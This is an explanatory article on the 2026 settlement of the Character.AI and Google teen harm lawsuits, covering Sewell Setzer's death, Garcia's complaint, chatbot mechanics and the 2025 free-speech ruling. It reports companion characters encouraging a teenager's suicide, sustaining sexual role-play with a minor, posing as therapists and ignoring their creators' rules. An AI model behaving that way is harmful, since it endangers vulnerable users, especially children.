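# The January 2026 settlement of the Character.AI and Google teen harm lawsuits

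## Character.AI and the law of injury claims

In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had brought over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. They settled with four other families, in Texas, Colorado and New York, at the same time and did not disclose the terms. Duffy's CNN article, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, ranked the suits among the first and most prominent over harm to young people from AI chatbots. The suits ended before any court had decided whether the chatbots caused the harm.

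### The app and its users

Character.AI is a companion chatbot, a program built to hold continuing personal or role-play conversations, often in the voice of a character. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on conversational AI at Google, founded its operator, Character Technologies, Inc., in November 2021. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

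Much of the public detail about the product comes from the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, a day after the filing that revealed the Garcia settlement. No court has tested the state's allegations of harm to children, but the complaint's dates and prices are less open to dispute. The founders opened the website to the public on 16 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and phone apps followed in May 2023.

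Character.AI had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, according to a press report that the Kentucky Attorney General cites. The company made some of them, but users made most, by Harrison Dupré's account, and could publish them for others to use. The characters included celebrities, historical figures, people from novels and television, and cartoon animals from *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*. Others presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A user could keep up a role-play with one character for weeks or months. The company did not close this free back-and-forth, usually called open-ended chat, to minors until November 2025, after all five families had sued.

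The number of teenage users is hard to determine. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told a court that 2.1 million US accounts belonged to people who had declared themselves under 18. The same officials put the total number of US accounts at more than 21.6 million, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). If both figures cover the same period, about one account in ten belonged to a declared minor. The true share is probably higher, since children could pass for adults by entering a false birth date. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites a July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that over half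 used them regularly.

Estimates of how long people spent on the app differ widely. Colin Adams, the company's chief executive, swore in October 2026 that it had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The Kentucky Attorney General gives over 20 million monthly users but only a little more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. Twelve million people at two hours a day would total about 43 billion minutes a month, roughly twenty times as much. Adams may have averaged only over people who open the app on a given day, and the two counts are more than a year apart. He also said that usage varies widely, which suggests a core of very heavy users and many occasional ones.

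The app was free to download. In May 2023 the company began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription, which included early access to new features and a longer memory for the characters. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024, equivalent to about 60,000 subscribers at full price, and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising started in mid-2025 and was bringing in $2.5 million a month by August 2026, close to half of all revenue. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, before the advertising began, so it could not have affected him. Subscriptions and advertising together did not cover the company's costs, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

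### How a character produces a reply

Every character starts as a name, a description and some example dialogue written by its maker. Character.AI calls this material the character's "definition". The rival app Chai works in much the same way. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers, lists a name, a persona and an example conversation as the things that define a character.

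In a hypothetical case, someone writes a character called the Lighthouse Keeper, who is lonely, gruff and devoted to the one visitor who still comes, and adds a few sample lines in the character's voice. A user who has talked with the Keeper every evening for a month now types that school was awful today.

The software first builds a prompt, the whole text that the language model receives. The user's new sentence is a very small part of it. Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, a Chinese translation of an engineering post from the company, lists what else goes in: the character, the type of chat, various attributes of the user, the user's own persona, "pinned" memories and the history of the entire conversation. The company was building billions of these prompts a day. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. When a chat grows too long for it,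 systems of this kind normally drop the oldest exchanges and keep the character's definition.

The model then computes a continuation. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The software picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because the choice is partly random, the same message can get different replies. Each reply is a plausible next line for the Keeper, a gruff, devoted man whose only visitor has had a bad day. It does not come from a stored script or a person.

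Training determines which lines the model treats as plausible. In the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model until it predicts existing writing well. That writing usually includes a great deal of fiction and dialogue, so the model can produce the speech of lovers, villains and many other characters. Developers usually then train it further on replies that they or their users have rated, which makes the kinds of replies they reward more probable. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company had full control over this process, including the safety filters, and that it designed the app for interactive entertainment rather than factual accuracy.

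Last of all, the new reply joins the conversation history. Tomorrow's prompt will contain it.

This loop is most of the reason a character can stay in a romantic or despairing role for so long. Each prompt includes the character's definition again, along with weeks of text in the same mood, some of it written by the model. The most likely next line is therefore romantic in a long love story and hopeless in a conversation where both sides have grown hopeless. A friend playing the same game might notice a change in the other person's face and stop. The model receives only text, and a line of despair that a user writes for the story can look exactly like one the user means.

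A developer can avoid this by training the model to be likely to break character when certain subjects come up, by putting a standing instruction into every prompt, or by running a second program that scans the messages and interrupts. But people use the product because its characters stay in role, and a character that recited a helpline number at every sad remark would be useless for fiction. The company has to decide when a character should break role, for adults and for children, and the Kentucky Attorney General accordingly pleads the product's human-like manner as a design defect.

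### From complaint to settlement

A US civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) describes what happened, whom she holds responsible and which legal claims follow, and asks for a remedy, usually money. She does not have to prove anything yet. Her lawyers need a reasonable basis for what they write, but complaints often rest on partial evidence because the defendant holds most of the documents.

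The defendant's first good chance to end the case is a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. If a man sues his neighbour for painting a fence an ugly colour, the judge can dismiss the case without finding out what colour the fence is, because ugliness is not a legal wrong. If he says the fence fell on him, the case goes forward, but the judge has not decided whether it fell. Newspaper reports that a judge has "allowed" a claim can obscure this distinction. The main ruling in Garcia's case, in May 2025, was on a motion to dismiss and found no facts.

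If any claim survives, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides hand over documents, answer written questions and take sworn testimony from each other's witnesses. In a chatbot case, that could include complete chat logs, the results of internal safety tests, and emails about what the staff knew of their younger users. Discovery gives both sides a reason to settle because it is slow and expensive, and it can also embarrass a company. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Otherwise the case goes to trial, usually before a jury. The plaintiff wins if she shows that her version is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in criminal court. The loser can appeal.

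The parties to a lawsuit can settle at any point, and far more civil suits end in a settlement than in a verdict. Typically the defendant pays and the plaintiff gives up her claims. The January 2026 agreements were settlements in principle, so the final documents and any necessary court approval were still to come. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit because of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise it, or to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings.

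### The claims and the shield

The families sued for negligence, wrongful death, product liability and deceptive trade practices. State law governs these claims, so the details differ between states such as Florida and Colorado, but the basic rules are much the same everywhere.

Negligence is carelessness that injures somebody. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, that he failed to meet it, and that his failure caused her a real injury. A shopkeeper who leaves a puddle of oil on the floor all afternoon is negligent towards a customer who slips on it. If she trips over her own shoelace instead, he was just as careless, but she has no claim because the oil didn't cause her fall.

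A wrongful death claim allows a dead person's close relatives or estate to recover damages for a death that another party wrongfully caused. If a lorry driver runs a red light and kills a cyclist, for example, the cyclist's family can bring a claim. The claim fails unless they prove the underlying wrong, which in this case is the driver's negligence.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a buyer's hand, the bottler pays even if the factory took every sensible precaution. This greatly helps plaintiffs, who seldom know what went on inside the factory. But strict liability covers only products, and lawyers have long argued about whether an app is one.

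A product can be defective in several ways. The exploding bottle had a manufacturing defect, a fault in making that one unit. A design defect is a flaw in the plan that every unit shares. A space heater has one if it is so top-heavy that a dog brushing past will tip it over and start a fire. Courts in some states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and courts in others ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost. A defect claim about a chatbot naturally focuses on design, because the company serves the same model to many people at once rather than making a separate unit for each.

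Under a failure-to-warn claim, a company can be liable if it knew or should have known of a danger in its product and did not warn people, even if the product could not reasonably have been made safer. For example, the label on a cough medicine that causes drowsiness has to mention driving, even if the medicine is good. The Kentucky Attorney General also makes this claim against Character.AI, alleging that the company never properly warned users or the parents of minors. The families' remaining claim, deceptive trade practices, covers misleading statements to customers, such as advertising an app as safe for children while knowing that it is not.

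An internet company facing claims like these will usually first consider a defense under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of content supplied by others. If a diner posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the website that carries the review. The law doesn't protect the website if its own staff wrote the review.

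A chatbot's reply doesn't fit neatly into either half of that example. On Character.AI, one user may have written the persona and another typed half of the conversation, while the company's model composed the reply. The Kentucky Attorney General considers only the model's part and argues that Section 230 does not apply because the replies are the company's own output, produced by its code, data and design choices. A defendant can answer that the model was following a script supplied by users. The wording of the statute weakens that answer, because anyone responsible even in part for creating content counts as a provider of it.

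## Sewell Setzer's death and Megan Garcia's lawsuit, 2024

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Orlando, Florida, filed the first of the five families' suits in October 2024, eight months after her son died. Her complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (Bergman, Jain et al., 2024), is the main public account of his last year, but no court tested its allegations. Two journalists who read some of his messages and interviewed her add to this account and sometimes contradict it. Roose first reported the story in a New York Times column, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024). Barron published a long article in the paper's magazine a year later, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025).

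### April 2023 to February 2024

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. The app was then rated 12 and over in Apple's store. He lived half the time with his father and half with his mother, his stepfather and two small half-brothers. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, but his mother told Roose that he had never had serious behavioural or mental health problems.

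At first he tried many characters, including a schoolteacher and several therapists. By the summer he was talking mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen, which he called Dany. Another user had made the character without permission from the rights holders. Setzer wrote to it under invented names such as Daenero. Much of the role-play was romantic or sexual, and Garcia alleges that it continued even though he had mentioned his age in his chats.

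By May or June 2023, according to the complaint, Setzer was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom, and he left the school basketball team. At the end of August he fell asleep in class and got his first demerit. He got seven more in October alone, by Barron's count. Late in the year he started paying for the $9.99 Character.AI subscription with a cash card his parents had given him for the school vending machines.

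His parents noticed the change and went through his social media, but found nothing alarming. When they took his phone away at night or as a punishment, he looked for old devices to use instead. They sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The complaint dates these sessions to November and December 2023, while Roose dates them to early 2024. The therapist did not know about Character.AI, though Garcia knew a little. She had once asked her son whom he was talking to, and he had told her that it was just an AI bot, not a person. Fortune reported that she felt relieved. Her complaint is consistent with this, since it alleges only that the parents did not know the "true nature" of such products.

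Setzer told more than one character that he was thinking of suicide, and their replies varied widely. In the exchange most damaging to the company, the Daenerys character asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed doubt about it, the character answered that this was no reason not to go through with it. Garcia also alleges that the character repeatedly brought up suicide, and that another conversation moved from suicide to sex.

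Barron found other replies that discouraged Setzer from suicide. In September 2023 a therapist character urged him to talk to his family or friends, or to contact a suicide hotline. The Daenerys character also generally objected when he used plain words such as "suicide". But when he wrote of "coming home" to her, the character told him to come, which is the most likely reply in a love story. Former Google employees told Barron that Character.AI's founders and their team had run into the same problem with an earlier chatbot. The team could easily get it to reply suitably to explicit statements about suicide, but people in distress often speak indirectly.

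On 23 February 2024 Setzer talked back to a teacher and said he wanted the school to expel him. His parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year. That day he wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany. Garcia learned only later that he had tried to reach the app on her Kindle and work computer. On the evening of 28 February he found the phone. According to the police report, as cited by Bergman, Jain and colleagues, he opened Character.AI and told the Daenerys character he was coming home, and its reply encouraged him. He took his own life moments later.

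### What the chat logs show

Garcia first heard the name Character.AI from a detective, who had found the app open on her son's phone. Over the next two months she got into his account by resetting a password and recovered some of his conversations. She also found the journal in his bedroom.

The logs are good evidence of what appeared on Setzer's screen, including the sexual role-play, the talk of suicide and the last exchange, but they are incomplete. The complaint lists two usernames, says he may have used others, and dates one important conversation only to "sometime in 2023". Users can also rewrite a character's reply, which is then labeled "edited". After Roose asked about the case, the company reviewed the account and said that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the more sexual and graphic replies. Most of the messages he received had no such label. Garcia's lawyers acknowledge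 the labels but say they cannot tell whether the original replies were milder or worse. They expected the company to have the originals.

Much of the rest is inference, and the lawyers mark many of their allegations "on information and belief", the usual phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. For example, they allege that Setzer used a feature that gave characters a realistic voice, based on an email the company sent him about it in January 2024. They also allege that a character calling itself a licensed therapist gave him mental health advice, but their screenshots of the character date from six months after his death. The claim that the app caused his decline rests on the order of events, his real therapist's view that he had some kind of addiction, and the final messages. Roose cautions that mental health problems in adolescents rarely have a single cause.

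The sources also disagree about what Setzer believed. Garcia alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys was not real. Roose writes that he knew she was not, and his answer to his mother supports this. But in his journal he wrote that Dany loved him and was waiting for him, and that he would "shift" from this reality to hers. He may have known what the software was and still felt and acted as though she existed. That would be enough to explain his attachment, but it would make it harder to say that the company deceived him, which one of Garcia's claims required.

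### The parties and the counts

Garcia contacted Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, in May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Jain's group brought the case with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that had already sued Meta, TikTok and Snap. The Tech Justice Law Project's press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, confirms both groups' roles and lists the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, as expert consultant. Matthew Bergman, the Seattle firm's founder and a former asbestos lawyer, told Roose that releasing the app was like releasing asbestos fibres in the streets.

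Garcia's lawyers filed the complaint in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando. The court stamped it 22 October 2024, though the lawyers dated it the 23rd and announced it that day. Garcia sued for herself and on behalf of her son's estate. Her lawyers' case page at Tech Justice Law, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, also describes the boy's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a client, but the complaint names only Garcia as plaintiff. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, its parent Alphabet, and up to fifty unnamed people or companies whom Garcia might identify later. She alleged that Google had contributed so much to the app that it counted as a co-creator.

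The complaint has eleven counts.

| Count | Defendants | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strict liability, failure to warn | All | They knew of the danger to children and presented the app as suitable for them |
| 2. Strict liability, design defect | Character.AI, Google | The design exposed children to sexual exploitation, false therapists and encouragement of suicide |
| 3. Negligence per se | Character.AI | The company broke laws against the sexual solicitation of minors |
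| 4. Negligence, failure to warn | Character.AI | A careful company would have warned users and parents |
| 5. Negligence, design defect | Character.AI | A careful company would have designed a safer product |
| 6. Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All | Aiming such a product at children was outrageous and caused Garcia severe distress |
| 7. Wrongful death | All | The wrongs in the first six counts caused Setzer's death |
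| 8. Survivor action | All | The same wrongs entitle his survivors to damages for lost support, mental pain, and medical and funeral costs |
| 9. Unjust enrichment | All | They kept the benefit of his subscription fees and personal data |
| 10. Deceptive and unfair trade practices | All | Characters passed themselves off as real people and as qualified therapists |
| 11. Loss of consortium | All | Garcia lost her son's love and companionship |

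"Negligence per se" means that breaking a safety law counts as carelessness in itself, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show separately what a careful company would have done. The law here was a Florida statute on computer pornography and child exploitation.

Garcia pleaded the same faults in separate counts of strict liability and negligence so that she would still have a case if a judge decided that a chatbot app was not a product.

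Garcia filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Judging by the summary in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), it repeated the account of Setzer and expanded the allegations against Google, alleging that the model behind the app originated there. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and dismissed the emotional distress claim.

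### The design choices Garcia blamed

*Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (2024), a Privacy World commentary for lawyers, observed that the suit drew on the usual strategies of product liability cases. Barron recounts earlier cases in which parents blamed a child's death on an Ozzy Osbourne song, Dungeons & Dragons or the video game Mortal Kombat. The parents lost every case. It is very hard to show that words and pictures are defective in the way a car's brakes can be, and the defendants could usually also invoke free speech. Garcia's lawyers therefore focused their case on how the company had built the app.

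They objected most to the software's human-like manner. Characters said "I", hesitated with an "uhm", stammered to seem nervous and often insisted that they were real people. While the software prepared a reply, the screen showed the three dots that phones display when someone is typing. Bergman, Jain and colleagues argue that none of this was necessary, and that the company did it because people use a product more when it seems human. They trace this effect to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s that many people took for a human psychotherapist.

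They also quote a Google research paper, co-written by Shazeer and De Freitas, which warned that people extend social expectations to human-like software "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". This is probably the most useful document in the complaint, because it suggests that the founders knew of a risk that does not depend on whether Setzer believed the chatbot was human.

The lawyers also allege that the app had no real barrier to minors and that it recommended characters that posed as therapists or were made for sexual role-play. They say its reminder that everything characters say is made up appeared in small type, and that the characters contradicted it. They also allege that the company trained its model on text full of sexual and toxic material, then trained it further on conversations with users, including children.

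The lawyers ran tests in June and August 2024, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds, to show that the company controlled what characters said. One tester created a character who was instructed never to kiss anyone, but the character kissed the tester after a few exchanges. A character designed never to swear supplied a list of swear words on request. In another test, a character the app had recommended turned a conversation sexual. The tester wrote 80 words in total, while the model wrote 4,135.

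These results help Garcia with Section 230, since they support her argument that the model, not the user who set up the character, writes everything after the greeting. They are weaker evidence about her son because they come from months after his death, and the lawyers say the company had changed some of the app's settings around July 2024.

The complaint also lists safer designs the company could have chosen: an adults-only app, a required paid subscription to keep children out, clear warnings in the app, parental controls, an easy way to report harm, more protective default settings, and the removal of human-like features. Some of these changes look cheap and easy, and the company did raise the app's age rating to 17 and over in the summer of 2024. The subscription is a poor example, though, because Setzer paid for one with his snack money. Removing the human-like features, such as a role-play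 character's ability to say "I" or express a feeling, would make the app a largely different product.

### What she asked for

Garcia demanded a jury trial and damages for her son's suffering, his medical care, his lost future earnings and her own loss. She also asked for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. She named no total, stating only that more than $75,000 was at stake, the threshold for a federal suit of this kind between residents of different states.

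Garcia also asked the court to make Character.AI warn children and parents that the app was not suitable for minors, filter harmful messages from both users and characters, and limit its use of minors' data in training. Her most drastic request was for "algorithmic disgorgement", an order to delete any model the company had built with improperly obtained data. Because the company's whole business depended on its model, deleting it could have cost far more than any award of damages.

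### Character.AI's response

Character.AI responded on 23 October 2024, the day the lawyers announced the suit. In a post quoted by TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, it said it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and offered condolences to the family. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told Roose that the company's rules prohibited promoting or depicting self-harm and suicide.

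Character.AI also announced new safety features. Messages containing certain words about suicide or self-harm would bring up a notice directing the user to a crisis line, and minors would see less sensitive content. Users would get a reminder after an hour on the app and a plainer statement that the character was not a person. Roose reported that the crisis notices had not been active when Setzer died. Some users had begun to see them by that October, but Roose could still discuss depression and self-harm without triggering one. A keyword filter would also have missed the messages about coming home, which the Daenerys character handled worst.

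In its motion to dismiss, the company argued chiefly that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' words were speech that users had a right to receive. It also argued that the app was a service, not a product. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the defendants also made several narrower arguments, including that they had no special relationship with Setzer that would create a duty to protect him, that the complaint described no simulated sexual activity of the kind the Florida statute covers, and that he had not suffered from any deception. Garcia's lawyers had prepared for a Section 230 defence by pleading that the company itself provided the content, but the judge did not list that defence among the main ones.

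Garcia responded to the motions on 21 March 2025. She argued that the defendants had designed a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, "would do these things", as quoted by Law360.

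## The May 2025 ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech

On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Orlando hearing Garcia's case, ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that stops the government from restricting free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway let the case go on, writing in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

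US courts apply the First Amendment to many claims for damages over words, even when both parties are private. They do so because courts are part of the government, and a judge who made a newspaper pay damages whenever an article upset somebody could silence it as surely as a censor could.

### Character.AI's argument

Character.AI argued that its characters' words are "pure speech", which gets the strongest First Amendment protection, unlike conduct such as burning a flag, which counts as expression only in some circumstances. It compared a chat with a character to a conversation with a computer-controlled figure in a video game, or with another person on social media. The Supreme Court had already extended First Amendment protection to video games, in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), and to the editorial choices of social media companies, in Moody v. NetChoice (2024).

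In its brief, the company also argued that users had a right to receive this speech "regardless of its source" (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). It cited Supreme Court decisions that had protected listeners even where the speakers had no clear First Amendment rights. Because the company did not rely on its own rights as a speaker, it avoided the awkward position of claiming the characters' words as its own in a suit over what they had told a 14-year-old.

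The company's last step was to argue that damages would burden the users' right, because a company that had to pay for harmful replies would restrict what its characters could say. Decades of decisions supported this argument. In its motion, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, the company pointed out that courts had consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss such claims against media and technology companies at the outset. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group, collected several examples in a brief supporting the company. In Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold a broadcaster liable to a boy who said he had become addicted to television violence and then imitated it. In Davidson v. Time Warner (1997), a Texas court rejected a claim over the rapper Tupac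 Shakur's music, reasoning that a duty to police recordings would leave only "the most bland, least controversial music" on sale. FIRE reports the same result for film producers, book publishers and game designers.

Garcia answered that Character.AI could not assert its users' rights, and that the output was not speech because no person had meant anything by it. Her lawyers cited Miles v. City Council of Augusta, a 1983 appeals case about Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and collected money from passers-by. When the city made them buy a business licence, they objected on free-speech grounds. In a footnote, the judges refused to consider Blackie's right to free speech because a cat is not a person. Character.AI replied that this humorous footnote had no bearing on the rights of listeners. This seems correct, since the listeners in this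 case, its users, are people.

### Conway's reasoning

Conway first considered whether the company could assert its users' rights. People who go to court can normally assert only their own rights, but the Supreme Court has often made an exception for sellers. In Craig v. Boren (1976), it allowed a beer vendor to challenge an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character.AI was in much the same position, because Garcia wanted to restrict its distribution of the app to its users, so she allowed the company to assert their rights.

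Conway called users' right to receive the chatbots' speech a "purported" right and put the word "speech" in quotation marks. The company could argue for that right, but it still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. An Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center incorrectly stated that she had found that users have the right.

The judge found that Character.AI had compared chatbots to protected media without explaining how they were similar, and she held that a general resemblance was not enough. In Brown, the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In Moody, it found that a platform expresses something by selecting other people's posts for a collection of its own. The judge found that Character.AI had not explained what its characters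 communicated in this sense. FIRE considers the resemblance self-evident, arguing that a person dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character and talking to fans would surely have First Amendment protection.

Garcia also wanted Conway to ask whether anyone had intended to convey a message. Conway accepted the company's point that this test was made for conduct, such as flag-burning, and not for words. But she reasoned that since conduct is protected when it is expressive enough to resemble speech, speech itself must be expressive. Courts had seldom needed to separate words from expression, because people had composed nearly all the words in earlier cases.

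To decide whether the output was expressive, Conway turned to a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in Moody, a case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. In Barrett's first example, a company writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position, and the algorithm merely carries out the company's choice. In her second, a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to work out what is hateful. Barrett asked, without answering, whether a human being had still made an expressive choice. Conway wrote that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter at this stage of the litigation".

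This was a weak basis for the ruling. As FIRE points out, Barrett was writing only for herself, about a situation that was not before the Court, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. She was also discussing the rights of a company that chooses what to publish, whereas Character.AI had invoked the rights of readers. The company's argument relied on the claim that readers' rights do not depend on a human choosing the words, and Conway did not explain why they should.

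She may have felt she did not need to. She ended by quoting a recent decision in a suit against a hospital group, in which another judge of her court had declined to dismiss allegations early in the case because the higher courts had not settled the law. Three youth organisations had urged similar caution in a brief that a University of Colorado law clinic wrote for them (Grigic, *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*). According to Encode's *Youth Advocacy Organizations File Brief in Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), they opposed dismissing such a novel case before the parties had gathered any evidence.

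### What she left undecided

Conway held only that Character.AI had not yet shown that chatbot output is speech. The company could have made the argument again at summary judgment or trial, with evidence of how its staff had trained the model and what they wanted it to say.

Conway also did not decide what would follow if the output were speech. The First Amendment allows the government to punish threats, for example, and to restrict some other kinds of speech if it has a good enough reason. Garcia had argued, according to Law360, that replies as harmful as the ones her son received would be unprotected even if they were speech, but Conway did not address that argument. She did not rule on the company's own rights as a speaker because the company had not asserted them. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so another judge could have decided a similar case the opposite way.

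Supporters and opponents both described the ruling as broader than it was. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project announced, "The First Amendment does not apply here." NetChoice, the technology trade group in the Moody case, said the court had ruled that the First Amendment does not protect AI output. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, stayed closest to the ruling's text when she called it a "punt" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025).

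The ruling mattered to the parties even though the court put off deciding whether chatbot output is speech. Media companies in earlier cases had usually got such suits dismissed before they had to hand over any documents, but Character.AI now had to answer the complaint by 10 June and prepare for discovery.

### The request for an immediate appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal until the case is over. The judge can allow an earlier appeal if the ruling depends on a disputed question of law that controls the case and a quick answer would help to finish it. Character.AI asked Conway to permit an appeal and pause the case while the appeals court considered the speech question. Google made its own request on a separate issue, which NetChoice (2025) describes as whether a company could be liable for aiding and abetting because it supplied ordinary cloud services.

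Several outside groups tried to file briefs in support. FIRE warned that an early ruling on a new technology can settle the law for decades. It cited Zeran v. America Online (1997), in which a federal appeals court first interpreted Section 230. The judges read the statute as giving internet companies broad immunity, and hundreds of other courts adopted their reading. FIRE feared judges might follow Conway in the same way before any higher court had considered the question.

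Conway refused all four requests to file such amicus briefs because she found them unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal, Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). The most detailed arguments for protecting chatbot output therefore played no part in her decisions. Garcia opposed the appeal. Her lawyers conceded that the speech questions might be important or controversial but said that answering them would do little to advance the case, Mealey's reported in *Family* (2025).

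By 15 July 2025 Conway had refused to let either company appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) summarises her reasons. One was that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her. This suggests that she thought some of Garcia's claims could survive even if the output was speech, although Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment barred them all. The other was that the appeals judges would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to review the ruling. That view fits her ruling better than FIRE's description of the speech question as one of "pure, abstract law", because if output is speech only when it expresses somebody's choice, a court has to know who chose what.

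The settlement ended the case before the appeals court could consider whether chatbot output is protected speech. After the settlement, AEI still described First Amendment protection as possibly the ultimate issue in chatbot cases, because it would probably defeat most negligence claims.

### Developers and users as speakers

Jane Bambauer, a law professor in Florida who teaches both free speech and injury law, called the opinion important the day after it came out (Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*). A month later, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that the opinion "misses the mark". Much of the criticism was that Conway had overlooked the people behind a chatbot's words.

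The fullest version of this argument is in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Branum's organisation, CDT. The brief begins with ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that Garcia's lawyers had also used as an example. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules for its replies. If a user mentioned "my mother", the program asked about other members of the family, but if the user mentioned "my father", it asked more about him. Weizenbaum could not predict every conversation, because the replies depended on what users typed, but the program expressed his choices and perhaps his assumptions about families.

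EFF and CDT argue that the same is true of modern developers, who select the training text, pay people to rate replies and write rules about what the model may say. The two groups compare this to a cable company's choice of channels, which the Supreme Court treated as speech in 1994 even though the company does not control every word it carries. FIRE instead cites Hurley (1995), in which the Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade could choose who marched, because their choices affected its message.

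But people made the cable programmes and the marchers brought their own banners, whereas nobody had written a character's reply before the model computed it. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that developers give a chatbot some rough parameters and then "it's on its own". The character that kissed one of his side's testers against its instructions gives this some support. The kiss did not express the wishes of the person who had created the character. It is also hard to see it as a choice by the company's staff, though they had trained the model that produced it.

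Garcia's argument also had a difficulty. FIRE quotes her amended complaint, which states that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control all C.AI characters". She needed that allegation to answer a Section 230 defence, so she was arguing that the company was responsible for the chatbot's words but that nobody had expressed anything by them. The two positions are compatible, since a factory can be responsible for a noise that has no message, but the distinction is harder to maintain when the output is English sentences.

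FIRE also claims that other courts have treated AI output as speech. Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over ChatGPT, and FIRE argues that output could not defame anyone if it were not speech. A federal court in California had blocked a state law against deceptive AI-generated images of election candidates. These cases are weak support because FIRE describes the conclusion it draws from them as implicit, and the California law restricted what people could distribute, not a chatbot's replies to a child.

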